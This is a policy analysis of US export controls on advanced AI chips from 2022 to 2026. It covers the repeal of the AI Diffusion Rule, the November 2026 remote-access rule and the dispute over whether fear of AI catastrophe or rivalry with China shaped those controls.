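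The delay also cast doubt on an older control. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different section of the regulations, according to the trade-law bulletin *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. When Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, sellers could therefore question whether it had also stopped enforcing the requirement for subsidiaries.

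BIS settled the point only on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. The law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reported that the agency's guidance confirmed the 2023 requirement still applied wherever a subsidiary was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Even if they were right about the law, exporters had spent a year without a clear statement of it. This was the one question on which Biden's and Trump's officials agreed about the goal.

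### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, when it was published in the Federal Register (document 2026-23529, 91 FR 74970). Like most of the earlier chip rules, it was an interim final rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

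BIS's 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires it. The term is a new label for AI and does not refer to machines that surpass people.

The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement, the three groups of countries and the national caps. BIS also deleted entry 4E091, so model weights are no longer on the control list. Licence requirements went back to roughly what they had been before January 2025, with a licence needed for exports to China, the other embargoed countries, and country groups D:1 and D:4.

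Morrison Foerster noted that two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived. One is the exception for chips on their way to a factory or warehouse. The other, more important part is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

BIS could keep the foreign direct product rule and still drop most of the licence requirements, because the rule determines only whether a foreign-made chip falls under American jurisdiction. A server full of H100s can now go from Taiwan to Poland without a licence, but BIS can still require one if the seller knows that the Polish data centre will rent the chips to a Chinese company.

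### Five countries and American companies

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, according to Johnson. Lutnick can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

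Companies with a US parent do not need this licence if the exporter reports the shipment. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, called the exemption a "five-country carve-out" for the big American cloud companies. The exemption gives a customer in Kuala Lumpur the same reason to use Microsoft or Amazon that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given, since a Malaysian operator has to apply for a licence to get its chips and an American one doesn't.

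Commerce also warned foreign governments that if they tolerate evasion, BIS may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or "downgrading the country's status" in the export control system. Eighteen months earlier, Commerce had said it was abandoning Biden's rule partly because the rule would downgrade friendly countries. The administration evidently objected less to ranking countries than to ranking so many at once without evidence against each.

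### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could usually rent one. BIS had advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, and it repeated this view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains the history. The advice dates from before anyone trained a large language model, and it left a large gap in the controls once companies built data centres full of Nvidia chips near China.

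BIS did not reverse its view that renting is different from exporting. Instead, it attached the new control to the chips. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

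Those chips would cost roughly $19 million at about $25,000 per H100, the price in the CSIS paper on the AI Diffusion Rule. They would make up a small data centre by current standards. Their combined TPP is less than half of the 26.9 million that the rule would have let an ordinary buyer import each year without a licence.

The limit is far below what a company needs to train a leading model. Running at 40% of their peak speed, as in the calculation for the country cap, 758 H100s would reach the old model-weight threshold of 10^26 operations in:

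10^26 ÷ (758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 333 million seconds, or about 10.6 years

The control therefore also applies to Chinese companies that rent chips to train smaller models or run finished ones for their customers. BIS says it meant to cover both training and running advanced models.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that a network joins into one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among linked buildings. BIS does not appear to do this for unlinked centres, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips must communicate constantly. It would work much better for answering customers' questions, since each site could run its own copy of the model.

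The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its business. For example, an operator in Thailand that bought chips to serve local banks would need a licence if it later offered a large number of them to a Chinese developer. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't ban these arrangements. BIS will review applications case by case, and a lenient administration could approve many of them.

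BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone, because it considered them less of a threat to national security. The exception matters to companies such as ByteDance, which analysts had expected to take large leases in Malaysia. It may be hard to enforce, because the same chip can be used both to rank videos and to train a language model, and the operator that rents it out may not know which the customer is doing.

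BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a contract manufacturer is a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The presumption is meant to stop deceptions like Huawei's orders to TSMC through shell companies. The new rule also gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut it when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

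The new rule ends data-centre operators' uncertainty about the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster warns that it also contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 may now have to defend deals they thought were lawful.

### Who wrote the rule, and the scandal at Nvidia

In its press release on the new rule, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. This is a strange description, since drafting export controls is BIS's job. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the president must exercise these powers mainly through Commerce, so the rule would have had to be issued under Commerce's name whoever drafted it. The press release does not explain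 why other officials drafted it, or why BIS made this public.

The statement is unusually direct evidence in the argument about origins. For most chip rules, researchers have to infer who influenced the text from dates, job histories and similarities of wording. Here the agency named the institutions that wrote the rule, though it named no individuals. Both institutions answered to a president whose advisers had spent a year attacking AI doomers, yet their rule uses a numerical threshold to limit access to computing power anywhere in the world.

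BIS released the rule during a crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after press reports about his ties to a business associate at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Officials suspected Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to McQue's NPR report, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Johnson cited reports that Megaspeed had made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips might have gone to China. These are allegations, and the investigation was still open when Huang returned.

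Huang was away for only 11 days. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November and said that information from the US government had left it confident he was not a national security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). The company said the information came from "senior levels" of the government, and Trump welcomed the decision (AFP, *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Nvidia's share price rose by about 30% when the market opened (Combs, *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*, 2026).

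The scandal probably explains the rule's timing but not its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but four days is too short to write 132 pages of regulation, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described officials as finishing a long-expected project. The scandal gave them a reason to hurry, because Commerce was facing criticism and Congress was likely to ask why Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

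Republicans who favoured strict controls were pleased. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited "for years". He supported the rule as a way to keep America's lead over China in AI.

### The old and new rules compared

| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
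|---|---|---|
| Where the most powerful chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | Embargoed countries, Macau, groups D:1 and D:4, and five named countries |
| National caps | 790 million TPP for each middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | None |
| Small orders | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP a year | Exception removed |
| American data-centre operators | Could build widely once vetted, with limits on the share of computing power abroad | Need no licence for the five countries if the exporter reports the shipment |
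| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Limited through conditions on buyers and operators | Licence needed above 12 million TPP |
| Model weights | Licence for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | No control |
| AI chips made abroad | American jurisdiction worldwide | American jurisdiction worldwide |

The change clearly helps Poland, India and Switzerland. They had been in the middle group, and a company there can now buy as many chips as it likes unless it intends to rent them to Chinese customers. The effect on Malaysia is mixed. A Malaysian cloud company that wanted 10,000 H100s would no longer have to worry about how much of a national cap other buyers had used. But the repeal made things harder for small Malaysian buyers. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had called burdensome, a company that wanted only 1,500 H100s could have bought them by signing a certificate.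 Under the new rule, it has to apply for a licence.

The choice of what to drop is some evidence about the doomer charge. Officials dropped the control on model weights, which had relied most on a fear of misuse, and kept or tightened the measures against diversion to China. Officials who thought that fear of catastrophe had shaped some of the rule and that the rest was sound would be expected to do this. So would officials who had no opinion about the rule's origins and simply wanted to please American companies and foreign governments, since the caps and the weights control would have burdened those groups most.

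The new rule's reasons are closer to the old ones than the politics would suggest. BIS warns that companies in embargoed countries could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, to spy and sabotage through computer networks, and to spread disinformation. Biden's officials had made the same argument about weapons and hacking. They had also worried about amateurs without state backing, whereas the new rule mostly lists things a rival government would do.

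## The case that fear of AI catastrophe shaped the controls

The AI Diffusion Rule is the strongest evidence for the claim that fear of an AI catastrophe shaped the chip controls. It capped sales even to friendly countries, and officials justified it partly as a way to gain time for safety work. Yet Nvidia and Oracle, which had the most reason to discredit the rule, attacked it for months without blaming doomers. David Sacks was blaming them by the end of May 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, and Nvidia began doing so in September.

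### The first attacks on the rule

Before BIS had published the rule, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck attacked a draft in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). He argued that country quotas would hand sales to Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. AI chips work in parallel, so a buyer who can't get the best ones can compensate by using more chips that are less powerful.

Glueck also complained that officials had designed the controls around "a fear of what could potentially happen", such as criminals using a language model to design a biological weapon. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which found that current models gave no meaningful help to people planning such an attack, though he accepted that later models might. His complaint comes close to the doomer charge, but he was describing a fear of terrorists, which BIS openly acknowledged,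 and he didn't attribute it to any movement. He also asked what the government wanted the extra time for. Someone worried about AI safety would answer that developers need time to make their models safe, and BIS gave roughly that answer in one sentence of its preamble a month later.

On 5 January 2025, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), Glueck wrote that everyone agreed the United States must control the use of AI chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction or to build frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. But he thought the rule was too broad. Banks, hospitals and phone apps use the same chips, he argued, while the few data centres that can train a frontier model draw so much power that officials could find them and regulate them alone.

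Nvidia came closer to alleging a hidden motive in its January statement, in which Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a measure "cloaked in the guise" of opposing China. Sacks later made much the same accusation, but he attributed the rule to doomers, while Finkle attributed it to an administration that wanted "bureaucratic control" over how companies design and sell computers.

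In February, Glueck wrote in *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) that officials had either made up the rule's market allocations or taken them from "the ivory tower of RAND", Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or the Center for American Progress. He gave no evidence, and he had relied on RAND's research himself two months earlier. His list looks more like a complaint about policy scholars in general than about the AI-safety movement, since the Center for American Progress is a mainstream Democratic think tank.

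None of these four documents mentions doomers, effective altruism or AI safety. Oracle did not object to controls on China. Glueck saw "no daylight" between the industry and China hawks, and he credited controls that began under the first Trump administration with frustrating Beijing's hopes of making its own advanced chips.

### The platform argument

Jensen Huang set out his main argument against the rule in a May 2025 interview with Stratechery, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the rule. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, and Huang thinks the same forces that made CUDA dominant will decide which country leads in AI. His argument has three premises.

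1. Developers follow the installed base. They write software for the chips that most people already have, and that software brings in more buyers.
2. Excluding American chips from a country builds a rival base. Developers there don't stop working on AI. They write for whatever chips they can get, and those chips improve. China matters most here, because Huang puts half of the world's AI researchers there.
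3. The rival base is then exported. Once Chinese companies have mature chips and software, they will sell them around the world.

If all three are true, a control meant to protect America's lead will shorten it. When the interviewer suggested that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule had brought Washington halfway to a sensible policy, Huang answered that China was about 90% of the issue and agreed that only 10% was done.

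In his March 2026 interview, also with Stratechery, he described in more detail how the exports would happen. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and companies in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States adopt them. American hardware will be ready to run models built on American chips, but models built on Huawei's chips may give buyers elsewhere a reason to buy from Huawei too.

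The first premise is the strongest, because Nvidia's own history and earlier contests between computer platforms support it. The second holds only if China can make enough good chips. On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, Huang said that American policy assumed China could not make AI chips and that the assumption was "clearly wrong" (Fortune, 2025). A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing disputed this by comparing Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. He said Huawei's chip for the following year would be worse than its current one, and he doubted that China would make anything dramatically better than Nvidia's H200 within a decade.

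Huang's later remarks raise another difficulty. By March 2026 Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China again, but the Chinese government was obstructing the sales. Huang said he wasn't surprised, because of course China wanted to develop its own industry. If Beijing was going to build a rival industry anyway, American exclusion did not cause it, although it may well have sped up the work and made it easier for officials to push Chinese companies towards local suppliers.

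Proponents of the third premise usually cite telecoms as the precedent. Glueck recalled how Huawei captured the African market with cheap, subsidised equipment, and Sacks has pointed to 5G networks. The Biden administration replied that Huawei had no AI chips to spare for export. Even if that was true in 2025, it could change by 2030.

Even if all three premises are true, they only show that the controls have a drawback. A policymaker still has to weigh that drawback against what China would do with the chips in the meantime. A chip sold to a Chinese laboratory in 2025 can train models that year, while the advantages of a dominant platform arrive over many years. Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years will therefore care more about the chips than someone who expects it to develop gradually, as personal computers did, and who will care more about the platform.

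This suggests a more plausible version of the doomer charge than the usual one. The AI-safety movement may have persuaded officials that the next few years would be decisive, even if it never persuaded them that AI might kill everyone. Many people in the movement believe both. An official who accepted only the first claim would have had a reason to give up market share for a temporary lead, and would have argued for doing so entirely in terms of China.

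The platform argument is also stronger against the AI Diffusion Rule than against the controls on China, because Indian and Polish companies wanted American chips and posed a much smaller military risk. Critics who have never mentioned doomers have made this argument against the rule. The CSIS paper on the rule, for instance, warned that it might "midwife" a rival set of chips, software and models led by China. The platform argument does not depend on Huang's claim about the doomers, so either could be right without the other.

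### Nvidia's interest in the outcome

Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Besides the $5.5 billion write-off, Huang said in May 2025 that the ban on H20 sales to China had cost the company $15 billion in sales. Nvidia also expected to lose $10.5 billion in revenue in the first half of that year. Huang would probably have opposed the controls whether or not they were good for the United States.

That is a reason to check Huang's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Checking matters most for the claims readers can't easily verify themselves. Anyone can study whether developers follow the installed base, but outsiders know much less about how Nvidia divides up factory capacity, which bears on its claim that selling H20s to China has no effect on its supply of other chips. Huang also treats Nvidia's lead and America's lead as nearly the same, but an American government might accept a smaller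 Nvidia if it got a weaker Chinese military in return.

The same standard applies to Nvidia's opponents. If Huang's profits do not refute his argument, neither does a donor's money refute the research it funds. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made this point when Roytburg asked him about Sacks's claims. He said that some wealthy people agreeing that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

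### Sacks's account of the rule's origins

Sacks gave the fullest version of the charge while he was Trump's AI czar, on the podcast he hosts with three other technology investors (All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*). He said Biden's chip policy came from "this EA [effective altruism] ideology, this doomerism" and was "not driven by this China hawk mentality", which he called "a convenient rebranding". He said he wanted to expose the connection because many Republicans did not realise where the ideas came from or who was paying for them.

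Sacks thought the Biden administration's AI policies matched the goals of advocates of what he called "global compute governance" too closely to be a coincidence. Those advocates want governments to regulate access to chips, write safety rules for AI, and sign international agreements. The administration issued a long executive order on AI, founded an AI Safety Institute, promoted international summits, and required a licence to export chips almost anywhere.

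There is evidence for this that he did not mention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit whose leaders think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, sent BIS a comment on the rule in May 2025. According to MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the comment covered how the rule bears on catastrophic risks and "the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development". Some of the people who most fear AI therefore saw chip controls as a possible tool for stopping it. But MIRI commented four months after BIS published the rule, so the comment can't show that MIRI influenced it.

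The resemblance can also be explained by enforcement concerns, since an official who had watched chips reach China through third countries would want a worldwide licence too. If Sacks's test were reliable, the Trump administration's own rule of November 2026 would also count as doomer policy.

Sacks then pointed to personal connections. Tarun Chhabra, whom he described as probably the most powerful Biden staffer on AI, had joined Anthropic, as had Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the AI Safety Institute. An Anthropic co-founder is married to the former head of Open Philanthropy. Sacks called this a tightly wound network. The network is real, but Chhabra and Kelly joined Anthropic after the rules were issued, and Kelly's institute did not write export controls.

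Sacks's best argument is that hostility to China can't have been the reason for Biden's limits on chips for the Persian Gulf, because the limits drove the Gulf states towards China. He sees a new cold war with two camps, in which the United States can either draw those states towards itself or drive them towards China. He thought the officials' real motive was "a desire to lock down compute".

The argument depends on China hawks agreeing about the Gulf, and they have good reason to disagree. One may worry most about losing the Emirates as a customer, and another about Chinese companies using chips in Abu Dhabi. The Biden administration had also tried to win the region over by bargaining, as in its deal with the Emirati company G42. This approach was slower than the one Sacks preferred, but its aim was similar.

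In June 2025 Sacks responded to concerns about diversion by telling a conference in Washington that people talk about AI chips as if someone could smuggle them in a briefcase, when they come in server racks "eight feet tall" that weigh two tons (Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). An inspector can easily check that a rack is still there. This is a fair point about theft from a large, well-run data centre, but it doesn't address renting, because a Chinese company can use a rack without moving it. The administration was less confident a year later. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips, and BIS confirmed that it was investigating possible illegal exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*).

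Sacks also weakened his case by saying that neither the executive order nor the AI Diffusion Rule would do anything about existential risk, the risk that AI escapes human control and destroys humanity. He meant this as a criticism of both, but if the rule wouldn't prevent the catastrophe, it is harder to believe that fear of the catastrophe produced the rule. He could reply that frightened people often adopt useless measures, or that the drafters meant the rule as a first step that would keep chips where governments could count them. Either reply might be right, but he would need evidence of what the drafters believed, and neither the resemblance nor the network provides that.

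He told his co-hosts there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and said he thought about it all the time. He put the chance that China wins the AI race at perhaps 30%, and thought the existential risk was much lower. Huang is more dismissive, and told Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia took up the doomer charge during a fight over a different measure, the GAIN AI Act, which was included in the Senate's September 2025 draft of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers certify that they had offered their chips to American customers first and that those customers had no orders waiting. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), it would also have stopped exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to any country. In that respect it was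 stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let British and Japanese companies buy as many H100s as they liked.

In its statement of 4 September, Nvidia applied the phrase "doomer science fiction" only to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said "should not be revived". It accused the bill's supporters of "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply", but making the two criticisms together suggested that the same people were behind both. Five days later, The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia was lobbying against the Republican proposal by presenting it as a product of left-wing paranoia about AI, which surprised the Republicans who supported it.

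Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the measure and called it an "America First amendment". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued for it by saying that chips were scarce, so each one sold abroad was one that American researchers and companies could not use. Nvidia said its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. Evidence about waiting lists and factory output could settle that dispute, whatever the bill's supporters believe about superintelligence.

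As with the earlier rule, opponents had good arguments that did not involve doomers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticised the bill as protectionism that would ration chips in favour of American buyers and address a shortage that did not exist. Huang met Trump in December 2025 and told reporters that the bill was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule, though he added that he supported export controls in general. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill soon after the meeting.

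### Chips and AI regulation at home

Much of what Huang and the officials have said about doomers concerns public opinion or AI regulation inside the United States, and has little to do with chips. These remarks are easy to confuse with remarks about chips because the same people make both, sometimes in one speech.

At the June 2025 conference, Sacks worried that "fear could overtake opportunity", citing bills in state legislatures and the difficulty of getting permits for data centres. He made the platform argument against the AI Diffusion Rule without mentioning doomers, saying the rule had "made diffusion a bad word" and would push other countries towards China.

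Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, has kept fear of AI catastrophe and chip controls further apart. He told an audience in September 2025 that the race with China was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share" (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025)). At another event that week he dismissed fears of unchecked AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). In 2026 he said the administration had tried to "undo" what the Biden administration was doing, but a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, shows that he was talking about energy and building permits. His October 2025 attack on the effective-altruist lobby did not name a chip rule either.

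Sacks's attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025 was also about public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. Adelstein replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

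Sacks gave up the title of czar on 26 March 2026, after using up the 130 days the law allowed him as a special government employee, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026)). He therefore made his 2025 statements as the official in charge of AI policy and his later ones as an adviser. In September 2026 he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had prompted new calls for regulation (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

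It is harder to tell whether Huang's March 2026 remark about the doomers in Washington referred to export controls. He made it just after a long exchange about selling chips to China, so a listener could reasonably think it did. But the harm he described was that Americans would be slow to adopt AI, as he thought Europeans had been slow to use the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. He also mentioned polls in which AI was losing popularity. In the July 2026 interview he again warned against slow adoption. He asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives.

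| Who and when | On chip controls | On AI regulation at home, or fear of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, December 2024 to February 2025 | The caps help Chinese suppliers, and officials wrote the rule without consulting industry | Current models give little help to people planning a biological attack |
| Nvidia, January 2025 | The rule is an overreach disguised as a measure against China | – |
| Huang, May 2025 | The rule is "exactly wrong for America" | – |
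| Sacks, May 2025 | "EA ideology" produced the rule and the limits on the Gulf | Anthropic exaggerates the risks to win headlines |
| Sacks, June 2025 | The rule pushes buyers towards China | State bills could cripple progress |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | The rule rested on "doomer science fiction" | – |
| Krishnan, September 2025 | Success means market share | Fears of unchecked AI are misplaced |
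| Sacks, November 2025 | – | A "Doomer Industrial Complex" has turned the public against AI |
| Huang, March 2026 | China should run on American technology | Doomers have frightened policymakers |
| Huang, July 2026 | – | Fear of AI is "science fiction" |
| Sacks, September 2026 | – | Fear of AI is "becoming a panic" |

Two of these statements blame doomers for a particular chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. Sacks made one in May 2025, which also covered Biden's limits on the Gulf, and Nvidia made the other that September. Nobody in the table blamed doomers for the October 2022 rule, the foundation of the whole system.

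### The regulatory-capture charge

Some critics suspect that greed shaped the controls more than fear did. Regulatory capture happens when companies turn a rule to their own advantage, usually at the expense of competitors. People have accused two groups of capturing chip policy.

The earlier accusation was of regulatory capture by cloud companies. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), came out the day BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule and had "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears" in its headline. The rule's terms give the accusation some support, since they favoured the largest American operators and would probably have upset Oracle's plans for Malaysia. But Glueck wrote that the rule's proponents were the ones claiming to protect the big American cloud companies, and that Oracle, which is one of them, hadn't asked for protection.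 If the accusation is correct, it explains why the rule favoured some companies over others without any need to invoke fear of AI catastrophe.

The other accusation is that AI developers benefit from the fear. In March 2026 Huang said that frightening people helps companies with their fundraising and "sometimes it helps them secure regulatory capture". In July he told Axios that some companies wanted regulations "to their advantage". He named none, and Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* noted that Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that have pressed Washington hardest about the risks. Sacks had gone further in May 2025, claiming that before Trump's election the country was on course to let two or three large AI companies win.

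The accusation that AI companies are faking their fear is hard to reconcile with the claim that doomers wrote the rules. If a company is only pretending to be afraid, its desire for profit shaped the rules, not its fear. The podcast's hosts disagreed about whether the fear was sincere. Chamath Palihapitiya said that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, while Sacks thought that the people there believed in the danger "all the time". Jason Calacanis tried to combine the two views by suggesting that sincere believers supply the arguments and companies with something to gain use them. That is possible, but anyone who makes this claim about a particular rule should be able to name the believers and the company that gained.

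Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule, writing in a submission to the government that the rule would help the United States extend its lead "by preventing China from accessing powerful AI infrastructure". The company competes with Chinese developers, so it stood to benefit, but it argued from rivalry with China, as a hawk would. Sacks could call this more rebranding, but then his theory becomes very hard to test, because a safety-minded company would confirm it by talking about either catastrophe or China.

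The text of the rule is evidence against the claim that AI developers captured its drafters. Its control on model weights covered the products that Anthropic and OpenAI would soon be making and exempted the open models that compete with them. Glueck mocked that exemption because officials would guard a model from America's adversaries only until its developer released it to everyone. A company that had captured the drafters would probably have asked them to control open models and exempt its own. It might still have accepted the control on its models in return for the limits on foreign computing power, but the rule would then have been a compromise at best.

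The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency who steered policy to the industry's benefit. As with Huang, these interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

### Mueller and the idea of a race

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and is a scholar rather than a chip seller, makes a deeper version of the charge. He thinks American policy rests on three false premises: that AI is a weapon in an arms race with a single winner, that the United States can use its control over chips to stunt China's whole digital sector, and that it can keep its lead by shutting others out. He traces the first premise to Nick Bostrom and the effective altruists. He also accuses frontier AI laboratories of seeking protection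 from foreign competition.

Mueller agrees with Huang that the controls are a mistake, but his argument that there is no AI race also counts against the Trump administration, where Krishnan wants to win the race through market share. David Friedberg raised a similar objection with Sacks on the podcast, saying that nobody won the Industrial Revolution and that factories ended up everywhere. Sacks agreed that the AI race has no finish line, but said that great powers still compete for advantage, as they do in an arms race. He thought AI might be improving exponentially, in which case being "even six months ahead" could matter a great deal.

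BIS could have used that sentence to defend the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to keep approved foreign companies about 12 months behind, which is useful only if a lead of a few months matters. Sacks and the Biden officials therefore held similar beliefs about how fast AI might advance but disagreed about how to stay ahead. If Mueller is right that these beliefs came from the effective altruists, then the effective altruists influenced both administrations.

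But people can believe in a technological race without having read Bostrom. In the 1990s the American government treated cryptography as a weapon and tried to restrict its export, until businesses and civil-liberties campaigners forced it to back down. Mueller uses this example to show that such controls fail, but it also shows that officials were treating a mostly civilian information technology as a military asset more than a decade before effective altruism existed.

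## The case that rivalry with China shaped the controls

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained in a speech why the United States would no longer settle for a small lead over China in computing. His reasons were about military and technological power. People who reject the doomer charge still give those reasons for the controls, and many of them are Republicans who want tighter controls than Trump does. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also accept those reasons, which makes it hard to separate rivalry with China from fear of catastrophe as motives. Others with the same fear think holding China back makes a catastrophe more likely.

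### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called the old policy a "sliding scale". The United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, so the limit on what China could buy rose as American technology improved. He said this was no longer enough for technologies that many others depend on, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them.

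BIS put this into practice by keeping the threshold at 4,800 TPP while Nvidia's chips improved. The H100's processing performance is 3.3 times the threshold, and the later GB300's is about 12 times the threshold, based on figures in the CSIS paper on the AI Diffusion Rule. The gap between what Americans can buy and what China can buy without a licence therefore widens each time Nvidia improves its chips, even if officials do nothing.

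Sullivan said advances in computing were "driving advanced military modernization efforts". He said the restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that, besides stopping adversaries from getting weapons, export controls could impose costs on them and "over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

He mentioned AI only in passing, as one of several computing technologies, and said nothing about it escaping human control. He ranked biotechnology and clean energy equally with computing. Someone who thought superintelligence was the main danger would be unlikely to list AI alongside clean energy, though a conference on technological competition was also an unlikely place to raise that danger. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, then issued rules whose stated reasons were military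 modernisation and mass surveillance.

Sullivan's later interviews are consistent with the speech. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that he had seen US-China competition as a defining feature of geopolitics "from the beginning". On The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he said the administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to avoid a conflict. He thought this could survive "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". By then he was evidently taking such AI seriously, but that is little evidence of what he thought in 2022, and former officials often remember their motives as more consistent than they were. The speech is better evidence because he gave it before anyone had accused him of anything.

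The design of the 2022 rule supports him too. It restricted what China could buy but not what American companies could buy, so chips denied to China were still available to developers such as OpenAI and Google, which were among the companies most likely to build the superhuman systems that worry the AI-safety movement. Fear of the People's Liberation Army was a reason to support the rule on its own, while fear of those systems was a reason only for someone who assumed that American developers were more careful than Chinese ones or that limits at home would follow.

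### Republicans who want tighter controls

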